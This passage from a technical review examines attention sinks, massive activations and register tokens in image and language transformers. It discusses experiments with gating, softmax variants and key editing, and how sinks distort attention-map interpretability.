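Registers again removed the artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps and slightly improved ImageNet accuracy, from 86.9 to 87.3 percent in the largest model. The Small model had no high-norm patches to remove, but its accuracy rose at least as much, from 81.2 to 81.7 percent, so registers must also help classification in some other way. Giving the classifier the registers along with the class token and the average patch brought no clear benefit, so any information the registers hold about the image's category seems to be available elsewhere.

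### Where the global information comes from

Ma and colleagues traced the information to the class token. They tracked patches from 100 photographs through DINOv2-L and selected background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object patch did. These patches first attended strongly to the class token, with an average weight of 0.40 at block 15. Their norms rose sharply around block 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around blocks 18 to 20.

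A simplified model shows how reading the class token could make patches resemble it. Suppose that a network has only attention and residual connections, that value vectors equal the tokens' own vectors, and that the class token's vector $h_C$ doubles in each layer. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that patch $i$ gives patch $j$, then

$$h_i' - h_C' = (h_i-h_C)+\sum_j a_{ij}\,(h_j-h_C),$$

where the prime marks the next layer. If every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, the weights in the sum total at most $1-\varepsilon$. The largest distance between a patch and the class token then grows by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$, while the class token's vector grows by a factor of 2. Relative to the length of $h_C$, the distance shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\varepsilon/2$, or 20 percent per layer if $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. This is a form of over-mixing. It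 doesn't explain why only some patches are affected or why their norms grow.

To test for a causal link, Ma and colleagues capped the attention weight from any patch to the class token and redistributed the excess among the patches in proportion to their existing weights.

| Cap on attention to the class token | Norm of affected patches | Norm of other background patches | Class token's attention to affected patches |
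|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that attention to the class token helps produce the high norms, though blocking it completely still leaves them at two and a half times the usual size. Blocking this attention also raised OpenCLIP's score on a segmentation test from 33.4 to 40.5 without retraining, so the patch tokens evidently represent their own part of the image better without information from the class token.

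It is less clear that the high norms depend on global information. Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main sink in the early layers of DINOv2-L and that patches become the main sinks in deeper layers. The cap therefore removes a sink as well as a source of information, and either change could lower the norms. Replacing the class token's value vectors with those from another image would separate the two effects. If the norms still rose, the particular information that the patches read would not be causing the rise.

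### Whether image models use what they store

In the experiment described earlier, Fesser and colleagues made such a replacement for the sinks themselves. In DINOv2 sinks whose value vectors have normal length, a value vector from another image could largely substitute for the original. These sinks therefore pass on mostly the same content for every image, even though a probe can predict the subject of the image from a high-norm token. In a DINOv2 model trained with registers, the registers took over most of the sinks' role. Most of these register sinks had very short value vectors, and a smaller group had ones of normal length.

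This is the strongest evidence against the idea that image models retrieve what they store in these tokens, but Fesser and colleagues measured the effect only on the final vectors of the patches. Global information could instead flow back to the class token, which attends heavily to high-norm patches in the last layers. Repeating the replacement and measuring its effect on the class token's prediction would test this.

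Registers hold details of individual images. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, used linear probes to predict an image's average color from DINOv2's vectors. The average of all patch vectors accounted for 73.5 percent of the variation, and adding the four registers raised this to 82.0 percent. They also trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct images. From registers alone, it recovered some color and texture but lost most objects.

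Drexlin and colleagues then gave a decoder the patches of an original image with the registers of a recolored version. The average color of the reconstruction moved about halfway toward the recolored image. With registers from an unrelated image, brightness shifted in the expected direction in 19 of 20 cases, and a measure of sharpness did so in all 20. The decoder therefore uses the information in the registers, but they trained it to do so. The experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses the color information in its registers.

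Networks can learn to store information in registers when they are designed to do so. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images together, each image has its own registers, which collect global information and exchange it across images.

### Comparison with language models

High-norm image tokens resemble the attention sinks of language models. Both have unusually long vectors, attract heavy attention, and occur at positions where the input has little information of its own, such as BOS tokens and periods in text. In both cases, a few hidden units in one feed-forward block produce the large values. The remedies are also similar, since registers and BOS tokens both give the model a token without content to use as a sink.

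High-norm tokens in image models differ from those in language models mainly in their location, which depends on the image because, without a causal mask, no patch has the first token's privileged position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the strongest sink in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was in the first position less than 0.1 percent of the time. High norms also appear later in image models, around layer 15 of 40 in DINOv2-G compared with layer 2 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. This may be because a model can identify the first token immediately but has to compare a patch with others to determine that it is redundant.

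In language models, the storage hypothesis can apply only to sinks later in a text, such as periods, line breaks and the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found.

Sinks could store information about a text even if their contribution is nearly the same for every token, because they could send every token the same summary of the text. This weakens a common argument against storage. Su and colleagues cite measurements showing that, in every head with sinks, the sinks' total contribution is nearly the same for all tokens, and they take this as strong evidence that sinks act as a bias independent of the input. Ruling out a shared summary requires comparing the contribution across texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B and found that the contribution was similar in other texts as well.

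### Catch, tag, release

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks that appear later in a text serve to label groups of tokens. A sink "catches" the attention of the tokens that follow it, "tags" them by adding the same vector to each, and "releases" them into the residual stream, where later layers can pick them out by their tag. They suggest that earlier explanations, such as sinks acting as no-ops or biases, are right about the first token and that theirs applies to the later sinks.

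The small attention layer described earlier, in which a separator tags the tokens after it, is the first of two layers in their example. The full network averages the numbers after the separator. Each number $x$ becomes the vector $(x,-1)$, and the separator becomes $(0,-s)$, where $s$ is large. Suppose that $s$ is 100 and the text is 3, 5, separator, 2, 4. In the first layer, the attention score from both 2 and 4 to the separator is 100, while their scores to numbers are at most 21. Nearly all their attention therefore goes to the separator, whose value vector is $(0,100)$. Adding this vector changes their second coordinate from −1 to 99, while the second coordinate of every other token becomes 0.

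In the second layer, the last token's score for each token can be the product of the two tokens' second coordinates. This is 9,801 for the two tagged numbers and 0 for the rest, so the last token attends equally to 2 and 4 and outputs their average, 3. The separator's vector only marks which tokens come after it and contains no information about the numbers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that averaging requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that a network with particular weights can average this way, and doesn't rule out other solutions. The later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds that the mechanism emerges when a network is trained on a small task of this kind, which is better support for the conclusion.

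There is also evidence from a real language model, Phi-3 Medium. On one prompt, a head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to. A similar grouping remained visible in the residual stream at layer 17. The later version reports that probes can read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. Similarly, in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a classifier detects false output from the attention that sinks receive, relying mostly on sinks with large value vectors. These findings show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because a probe can also read information that the model never uses.

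Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism's importance indirectly by pruning the model, or removing weights to make it smaller. They compared the OATS method, which preserved the sinks, with two methods that lost some of them. All three pruned models did about equally well on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model outperformed the other two, one of which did not benefit from examples.

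We would expect this result if tags help a model keep the examples apart. But different pruning methods change weights throughout the model, so something other than the sinks could have caused the gap. A cleaner test would remove only the tag from the residual stream at the layer after the sink. Swapping the tags of two examples would then show whether the model uses them to tell the examples apart.

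### Sinks in audio-visual models

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) studies sinks in models that process video, sound and text together. It argues that the sink's value vector is a "global signal" that organizes the other tokens' representations. Its evidence concerns what happens when the sink changes, and it does not try to decode information about the input from the vector.

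The first experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni removed single heads that attended strongly to the sink. The effect on a test of audio-visual hallucination ranged from a gain of 1.4 percent to a loss of 3.9 percent, with no clear relation to how much attention the sink received. The losses show that some of these heads are useful, but their usefulness may not depend on the sink, because each head also attends to other tokens.

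Yoo and colleagues then set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent on one video question-answering test and from 54.1 to 48.6 percent on another. They conclude that the key carries meaningful information. A simpler reading is that the model depends on its sink and that this coordinate attracts attention to it, as in language models with massive activations.

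In their most informative experiment, they tried to put more information into the sink by lifting the causal mask for sink tokens from the layer where sinks first appear to the second-to-last layer. This let the sink tokens also attend to later parts of the input. The head outputs at the sink positions hardly changed, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points across two models and two tests. They interpret the gains as a sharper global signal, but the results fit better with the sink acting as a nearly constant bias.

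Massive activations may explain why so little changed, because they make normalization shrink whatever attention adds to the token's other coordinates almost to zero. A sink with massive activations is therefore a poor place to store information. A probe can still detect small differences if it learns large enough weights, but the later blocks may not have learned such weights.

### Turning the BOS token into a summary

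*BOS Summary* reports larger gains from a similar change. While the model reads the prompt, the BOS token can attend to the entire prompt at a single layer. All other tokens keep the usual mask, and no weights change. Later tokens already attend heavily to the BOS token, so they can easily access any information it gathers.

The researchers tried to identify which of 500 inputs a BOS token came from by comparing its vector with the average vector of each input's other tokens. Random guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time. At the best layer, the method worked for the modified BOS token in 68 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B.

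Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on four tests with images from 77.3 to 78.6, and Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four text-only tests from 56.2 to 60.9. The benefits were uneven. For example, Llama did better on a conversational question-answering test when it answered directly, without the method or step-by-step reasoning.

The models may have improved without reading the summary. The change also weakened the sink and moved some attention from the BOS token to the image or the question, which alone might help. This shift cannot easily explain the whole pattern, though, because attention to the BOS token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, which improved more.

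The contrast with the audio-visual models may come from the choice of layer. *BOS Summary* chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the questions. If the best layer often comes before the model produces its massive activations, the summary would be added while the BOS token's vector is still short, which would explain why more information gets through. Adding it that early might also interfere with the massive activations, which would explain why the sink weakens.

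Giving the model a BOS summary from a different prompt would show whether the model uses the summary's content. If accuracy improved as much as with the prompt's own summary, the benefit would come from the weaker sink. If the answers got worse or drifted toward the other prompt, the model would be using the content. Even then, the result would apply only to the modified model.

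## Which design changes remove sinks or massive activations, and at what cost

Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed many parts of the transformer design, one at a time, and trained 7-billion-parameter models to see whether sinks and massive activations still formed. Their standard model follows Llama and has 32 attention heads of size 128 in each layer. The models in the last six rows of the table multiply the heads' outputs by learned factors between 0 and 1, called gates.

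| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Normalizing queries and keys, not the whole input | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Feed-forward blocks with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3 | 3,369 |
| Feed-forward blocks with one linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9 | 688 |
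| Attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |
| 32 heads of size 8 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |
| 512 heads of size 8 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,205 |
| Gate per channel, from the token's current state | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Gate per head, from the token's current state | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| One gate for all heads, from the token's current state | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
| Fixed gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |
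| Gate from the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1 | 1,755 |
| Gate from the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1 | 1,966 |

The perplexities have only one decimal, so a change that raises the loss by less than about 0.01 may not show up here.

### Changing the normalization

Extra normalization after each block cut the largest activation by a factor of seven and left the sinks almost unchanged. Before the learned gains are applied, RMSNorm scales a vector of 4,096 coordinates to a length of 64, so no coordinate can exceed 64. Unless the gains are very large, a single feed-forward block can no longer add a value in the thousands to the residual stream.

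Activations were smallest when the model normalized only queries and keys instead of each block's whole input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys. Massive activations may also be harmful in this design, because the value vectors are computed from the block's unnormalized input and an activation in the thousands would reach them at full size.

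DynamicTanh replaces normalization with the function $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, which acts on each coordinate separately. A huge coordinate then cannot shrink the others, so massive activations can no longer give the sink a nearly constant key. The sink rate still rose to 61 percent, with the first token as the sink, but the researchers did not identify the mechanism.

GPT-2's sink is similarly robust. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that for each part of GPT-2 that helps create its sink, models without that part also form sinks. A design change that removes one known cause of sinks may therefore have little effect on how many form.

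Researchers disagree about how much DynamicTanh harms performance. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The standard model reached a loss of 1.964 with a learning rate of 0.0043. With DynamicTanh, training was stable only at the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005, and the loss was 2.216. The low learning rate itself probably explains part of the higher loss, but they do not report a standard model trained at the same rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no harm from DynamicTanh, possibly because they used a learning rate of 0.0003. Even if DynamicTanh works well at low learning rates, being unable to train faster is a real drawback.

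### Changing the feed-forward blocks and heads

Llama's feed-forward blocks produce massive activations by multiplying two projections of the same input, but other designs produce them too. With GELU blocks, an older type that has two matrices and no such product, activations peaked at nearly the same value. When single linear layers or attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks, large values built up gradually over many layers and peaked below 700. Sinks became more common with all three replacements.

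Reducing the size of each head from 128 to 8 nearly eliminated the sinks but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. Some of this increase comes from the lower total attention capacity. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the total size constant by using 512 small heads, perplexity still rose to 10.7.

### Why only some gates remove sinks

A sink already works as a gate. Suppose that the sink $s$ has a value vector of zero, and let $\beta_j$ be the attention weights that the other tokens would have without it. The head's output is then

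$$o=\sum_{j\neq s}\alpha_j v_j=(1-\alpha_s)\sum_{j\neq s}\beta_j v_j.$$

A sink with attention weight $\alpha_s$ multiplies the head's ordinary output by $1-\alpha_s$, so a weight of 0.97 has the same effect as a gate of 0.03. A head with its own gate can stay inactive without a sink.

A fixed gate cannot replace the sink, because it adds nothing that a standard model lacks. If $c$ is the vector of fixed factors and $W_O$ the matrix that follows, then

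$$W_O\,(c\odot o)=\big(W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)\,o.$$

A standard model could therefore get the same result by learning a different $W_O$. The factor has to be close to 0 at some tokens and close to 1 at others, so the gate must depend on the input.

A gate that depends only on the current token's embedding varies from token to token but not with the context. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is useful when the preceding token is an apostrophe, and the current token's embedding does not contain that information. The token's state in a later layer can, because it includes information from earlier tokens. A single gate for all heads fails because it turns every head down at once, although different heads are useful at different tokens.

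### Gated attention in larger experiments

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about 30 variants of gating. Their best version computes the gate from the normalized copy $\tilde h$ of the current token's stream:

$$o'=o\odot\sigma(W_g\tilde h),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The table covers mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters (2.5 billion active per token), trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column shows the largest value in each layer, averaged across layers, so its numbers are not comparable with those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

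| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation, layer average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Per channel | 0.116 | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head | 0.172 | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Per channel, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On value vectors instead of outputs | 0.221 | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Fixed | 0.335 | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
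| Per channel, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row depends on the input and differs between heads, but it can never fall below 0.5, and the sink stayed at nearly full strength. A gate apparently replaces the sink only if its value can get close to zero.

Gates on the value vectors reduced the activations by 88 percent but left much of the sink in place. This fits the finding from the V-scale experiments that large activations depend on the gradients flowing back through the sink's value vectors, since a nearly closed gate weakens those gradients.

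Removing the sink does not explain all of the improvement in perplexity. The gate limited to 0.5–1 left the sink nearly intact but achieved almost half of the full improvement. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. In a standard head, the value and output matrices combine into a single linear map of limited rank. An input-dependent gate between them makes the map more flexible.

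The paper also attributes the fixed gate's drop in perplexity, from 6.026 to 5.917, to nonlinearity. This explanation cannot be right, because multiplying by a constant is linear. The fixed gate may have changed the course of training, or the gain may be partly chance. The added parameters are not the main reason gating helps, since models with as many or more extra parameters elsewhere only reached perplexities of 5.953 to 5.979.

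Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates and from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in bfloat16. Extra normalization after each block also keeps large values out of the residual stream, and it lowered the ungated model's perplexity at the higher rate from 9.20 to 7.41, which supports their explanation. The gates slowed the model by less than 2 percent.

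Gating made the largest difference when the researchers extended the context beyond the length used in training. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, models trained for 32,000 tokens scored about the same at that length, 79.5 without gates and 79.8 with them. The researchers then adjusted the positional encoding to extend the context to 128,000 tokens without further training. At the new length, the models scored 31.7 without gates and 58.8 with them. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding.

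How much gating helps also depends on the size of the initial weights. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, found that in models with 1.5 billion parameters, gating lowered the loss by about 0.004 with initial weights of the usual size and by about 0.047 with much smaller ones. Without gating, the smaller initial weights strengthened the sink.

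### Softmax with an extra term

Changing the softmax formula also lets a head stay inactive. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, described standard attention as having an off-by-one error. His proposed correction, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains, adds a constant to the denominator:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

This is the same as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Since $e^0=1$, the token adds 1 to the denominator, and its zero value vector adds nothing to the output.

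The weights of the real tokens can now all be small. If 100 tokens all have a score of 5, each gets a weight of almost exactly 1 percent. If they are all −5, each gets 0.4 percent, and the head's output shrinks to 40 percent of its ordinary length. If they are all −10, the output shrinks to less than half a percent of that length.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, replaces the constant 1 with $e^{b}$, where each head learns its own score $b$. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the same step as giving the score a share of the softmax and then discarding that share without rescaling the rest. According to Su and colleagues, MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same method. Some papers call the learned score an attention sink, although it does not belong to any token. Although $b$ is fixed after training, it can switch a head on and off, unlike a fixed gate, because the real tokens' share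 of the softmax rises and falls with their scores.

Researchers disagree about whether adding a learned score to the softmax removes massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that GPT-OSS, which has such a score, has neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both on the BOS token of GPT-OSS 20B, with the sinks strongest in the middle layers. They suggest that the model still needs the BOS token because the learned score has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but cannot add a constant vector to the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra key and an extra value, and it had no massive activations, which would be consistent with this explanation.

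The disagreement about sinks may come partly from averaging. GPT-OSS alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens and so often cannot reach the BOS token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would make a sink that appears in every other layer look weaker. Averaging explains less of the disagreement about massive activations, because a value in the thousands should remain visible. Chen, Tian and colleagues also saw an abrupt jump in GPT-OSS's activations, so the evidence favors the view that massive activations persist.

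Sigmoid attention drops the normalizing sum over tokens and gives each token an independent weight of $\sigma(s_{ij})$, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Qiu, Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this change removed sinks. Sinks also disappeared when Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo used ReLU attention in small models.

Sigmoid attention causes difficulty at the start of training, when scores are close to zero and every weight is about 0.5. With 1,000 tokens, the weights add up to about 500 instead of 1, and the head's output is about 500 times as large as with softmax. Qiu, Huang and colleagues blame such large outputs for the instability that other researchers have reported. Subtracting $\ln 1000$ from every score would bring the initial total back to about 1, but the right amount to subtract depends on the number of tokens.

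### Recent models and million-token contexts

Qiu, Huang and colleagues found ordinary sinks and massive activations in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, had weaker sinks and no massive activations. Its largest value was only 38.5.

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can read a million tokens, combines gates with linear attention. A linear attention layer updates a fixed-size summary with each token instead of using softmax to distribute weights over all earlier tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026), 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention, and the other 24 use gated attention over the whole text.

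It is unknown whether Kimi K3 has sinks at a context length of a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues note that published measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens and that Kimi K3's developers reported only benchmark scores at a million.

Learned scores should work less well than gates in very long texts, because a fixed score takes a smaller share of the attention as the text grows, as a sink token's score does. A learned score of 10.4 takes 97 percent of the attention against 1,000 tokens that each score 0, but only 3 percent against a million. A gate on the output has the same effect at any length. Layers that attend only to nearby tokens would avoid the problem.

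Rizwan and colleagues tested gates in models with about a million parameters and got an inconclusive result. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6 to 26.1 percent with gates, but it ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent across three runs of the ungated model. The gates had also barely learned to close, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the models that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained for much longer.

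Rizwan and colleagues also trained the ungated model to predict only the answer to a question at the end of each text, and attention to the first token fell to 4.9 percent. Attention spread evenly over these 96-token texts would give 4.4 percent, so there was practically no sink. This fits the no-op argument, because most positions no longer had to produce a useful output and their heads had nothing to suppress. Gates or a different softmax can also remove sinks without changing the objective, so both the objective and the architecture contribute, although Rizwan and colleagues conclude that only the objective does.

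### From removable to functionless

It is tempting to infer from these experiments that sinks and massive activations do nothing useful. The argument would run as follows:

1. Researchers can train models that have almost no sinks, or much smaller activations.
2. These models predict text as well as standard models.
3. If a pattern were useful, a model trained without it would predict text worse.
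4. Therefore sinks and massive activations are not useful.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that sinks and massive activations need not occur together, and they interpret sinks as a learned substitute for gates.

There is good evidence that gated models without these patterns predict text as well as models with them, and they often do slightly better. The evidence for other changes is weaker. Small attention heads clearly made predictions worse, and how much DynamicTanh worsens them depends on the learning rate.

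The main objection is that a model trained without a useful pattern may have something else that serves the same function. The gating experiments strongly suggest this. Sinks almost disappeared with gates that could close each head separately at particular tokens, and largely remained with gates that were fixed, shared by all heads or unable to close. If sinks did nothing, we would not expect the result to depend on exactly the features that a gate needs to replace a sink.

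The argument is stronger for massive activations, because extra normalization reduces them without a gate and the model predicts text at least as well. Their role in forming sinks is therefore replaceable, though models that have massive activations may still rely on them to form sinks.

### Whether training needs large values

Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that large values help training by scaling down everything else. A sink reduces the other tokens' attention weights through softmax, and a large coordinate shrinks the other coordinates through RMSNorm.

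This account also applies to outlier features, the coordinates that are large on most tokens. In one model, the RMSNorm gain for such a coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The coordinate therefore affects the scale of the others but contributes almost nothing itself, much like a sink with a high attention weight and a short value vector.

One experiment tested whether models need these large values by clipping the residual stream during training, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold. "Gated normalization" in the table means an additional gate after every RMSNorm.

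| Design | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 or 10 | – | training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at a threshold of 10 made training fail without gates but raised the loss by only 0.003 with them, so clipping alone doesn't cause the failure. This is the best evidence that gates serve a function that large activations otherwise would. The differences between the gated models are small enough that they could be due to chance.

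Gated normalization also helped in a larger model, a 24-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that already had gated attention. It raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8 and slowed the model by less than 3 percent. Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, but it works badly with extreme values. With this rounding, the average score was 53.4 with gated normalization and 50.9 without it.

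The paper's subtitle calls this kind of rescaling "essential for transformer training", which is too strong. One of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models had no gates and a largest activation of only 92, yet it predicted text as well as the standard model. Large values seem to be necessary only in the standard arrangement, where normalization comes before each block and heads have no gates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues also leave open why rescaling helps training.

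### Removing a sink after training

Removing a sink from a trained model can do more harm than training a model without one, because the trained model's other weights have adapted to the sink.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* shows how much such adaptation matters in Qwen3-4B. From the layer where massive activations arise onward, the researchers zeroed some coordinates of the first token's input to attention, starting with those with the largest RMSNorm gains. The table gives the average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

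| Share of coordinates set to zero | Applied after fine-tuning (%) | Applied during fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10 percent | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 70 percent | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100 percent | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The researchers conclude that weakening a sink helps and removing it completely is harmful. Weakening it improved results by half a point or less, which is little evidence of a benefit. Complete removal is clearly harmful, but much less so when the model can adapt. It lowered accuracy by 26.5 points when they changed a trained model without fine-tuning it, and by 2.2 points when they fine-tuned the model with the change in place.

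Setting all the coordinates to zero still leaves a sink. If the key and value maps have no bias terms, the first token's key and value become zero, so its score is 0 for every query, which makes it equivalent to the extra token in Miller's formula. The experiment therefore replaced a sink whose score the model had learned with one whose score is always 0, and the other weights had not adapted to the change. The 2.2 points that remained after fine-tuning could come from the design itself or from too little time to adapt, since fine-tuning is far shorter than the original training.

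Successful designs without sinks usually give heads another way to stay inactive, so neither removing sinks nor training without them shows how much this ability matters. Researchers could test this by training models in which every value vector has the same length. Attending to a single token would then always add something to a head's output, so a head could stay inactive only if the value vectors of several tokens cancelled. If the ability to stay inactive matters, these models should predict text clearly worse than standard ones, and adding gates should remove most of the difference.

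## How these artifacts mislead interpretability research

### Attention maps that point to the wrong patch

A vision-language model turns an image into patch tokens, which a language model processes together with a question. Researchers often treat the attention map, which shows how much attention each patch receives from the question, as a record of where the model looked. Some methods also use the map, for example to zoom in on the patch with the most attention.

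Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, asked ten models about small objects in large photographs, each of which came with a box around the object. They counted a patch outside the box as a visual sink if it received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven models, visual sinks held 24 to 81 percent of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest.

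The language model, not the image encoder, seems to determine whether visual sinks form. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models. Visual sinks receive 2 percent of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B.

Visual sinks attract attention in the same way as the text sink, usually the first token. Their keys point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys of eight random patches with the text sink's in one layer of each of four models, those patches received 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image.

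To clean the map, they changed only the part of a visual sink's key that lies along this direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the text sink's key and $m$ is the median of $k_j\cdot u$ over all patches, the new key is

$$k_j' = k_j-(k_j\cdot u-m)\,u.$$

The patch keeps its value vector and the rest of its key, but no longer stands out along $u$. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B.

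| Measure | Original keys (%) | Edited keys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of in-image attention on one patch | 25 | 4 |
| Images where the most-attended patch is on the object | 0 | 47 |
| Question's attention to the text sink | 57 | 67 |
| Correct answers | 73 | 73 |

The freed attention went to the text sink. Attention to the object did not rise, and the object ranked first only because the sinks no longer ranked above it. The raw map therefore misled readers by highlighting patches that the model hardly used.

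The choice of layer matters as much as the edit. Sinks appear about halfway through this model's layers. In the best single layer, the original map already located the object in 80 percent of images, but finding that layer requires the boxes, which an analyst usually does not have.

Zhang and colleagues also had the models zoom in on the most-attended region when their predictions became uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the zoomed region missed the object 78 percent of the time with the raw map and 10 percent with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of model and test, zooming raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

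Deleting every patch above the threshold of 100 works less well than the key edit. In the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, the object ranked highest in 20 percent of images after deletion, compared with 45 percent after the key edit. Deletion can also remove patches on the object itself. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no visual sinks, 85 percent of the patches above the threshold were on the object.

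### The exception of Gemma 4

Most layers of Gemma 4 let a token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. When a large image separates the question from the text sink, the question's tokens cannot attend to that sink in these layers, and a few image patches become sinks instead. Unlike the sinks in the other models, these patches have value vectors of ordinary length.

Zhang and colleagues measured the sinks' total contribution to a head's output in the layer where the sinks were strongest. In the three Gemma 4 models, the norm of this contribution was 100 to 120 percent of the norm of the whole output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. In the four other large models with visual sinks, it was 3 to 16 percent.

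Shrinking the image so that the question could attend to the whole prompt cut the image's share of the question's attention from 51–60 percent to 14–19 percent. Most of the difference went to the text before the image. This supports the idea that image patches serve as sinks when the text sink is out of reach, although the smaller image also contained less detail.

Editing the keys shifted Gemma 4 12B's answer probabilities much more than those of the other large models. However, the edit barely weakened Gemma 4's sinks, so the length of the vector they contribute is better evidence than this shift that they affect the output. That length does not show that the sinks carry information about the image, because they could add the same long vector for every image, as some sinks in DINOv2 nearly do. Replacing the sinks' value vectors with those from another image would show whether they carry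 such information.

### Contribution weights

Multiplying a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector gives a better estimate of its influence than the attention weight alone. But this estimate still ignores direction, so it misses cases where two long vectors cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) proposes a measure that includes direction.

Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix, so that the head adds $o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ to the residual stream of token $i$. The contribution weight of token $j$ is the part of its term that lies along the output, as a share of the output's length:

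$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot(\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}.$$

Summing over all tokens gives $o_i\cdot o_i/\lVert o_i\rVert^2=1$, so contribution weights add up to 1, just like attention weights. A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and therefore

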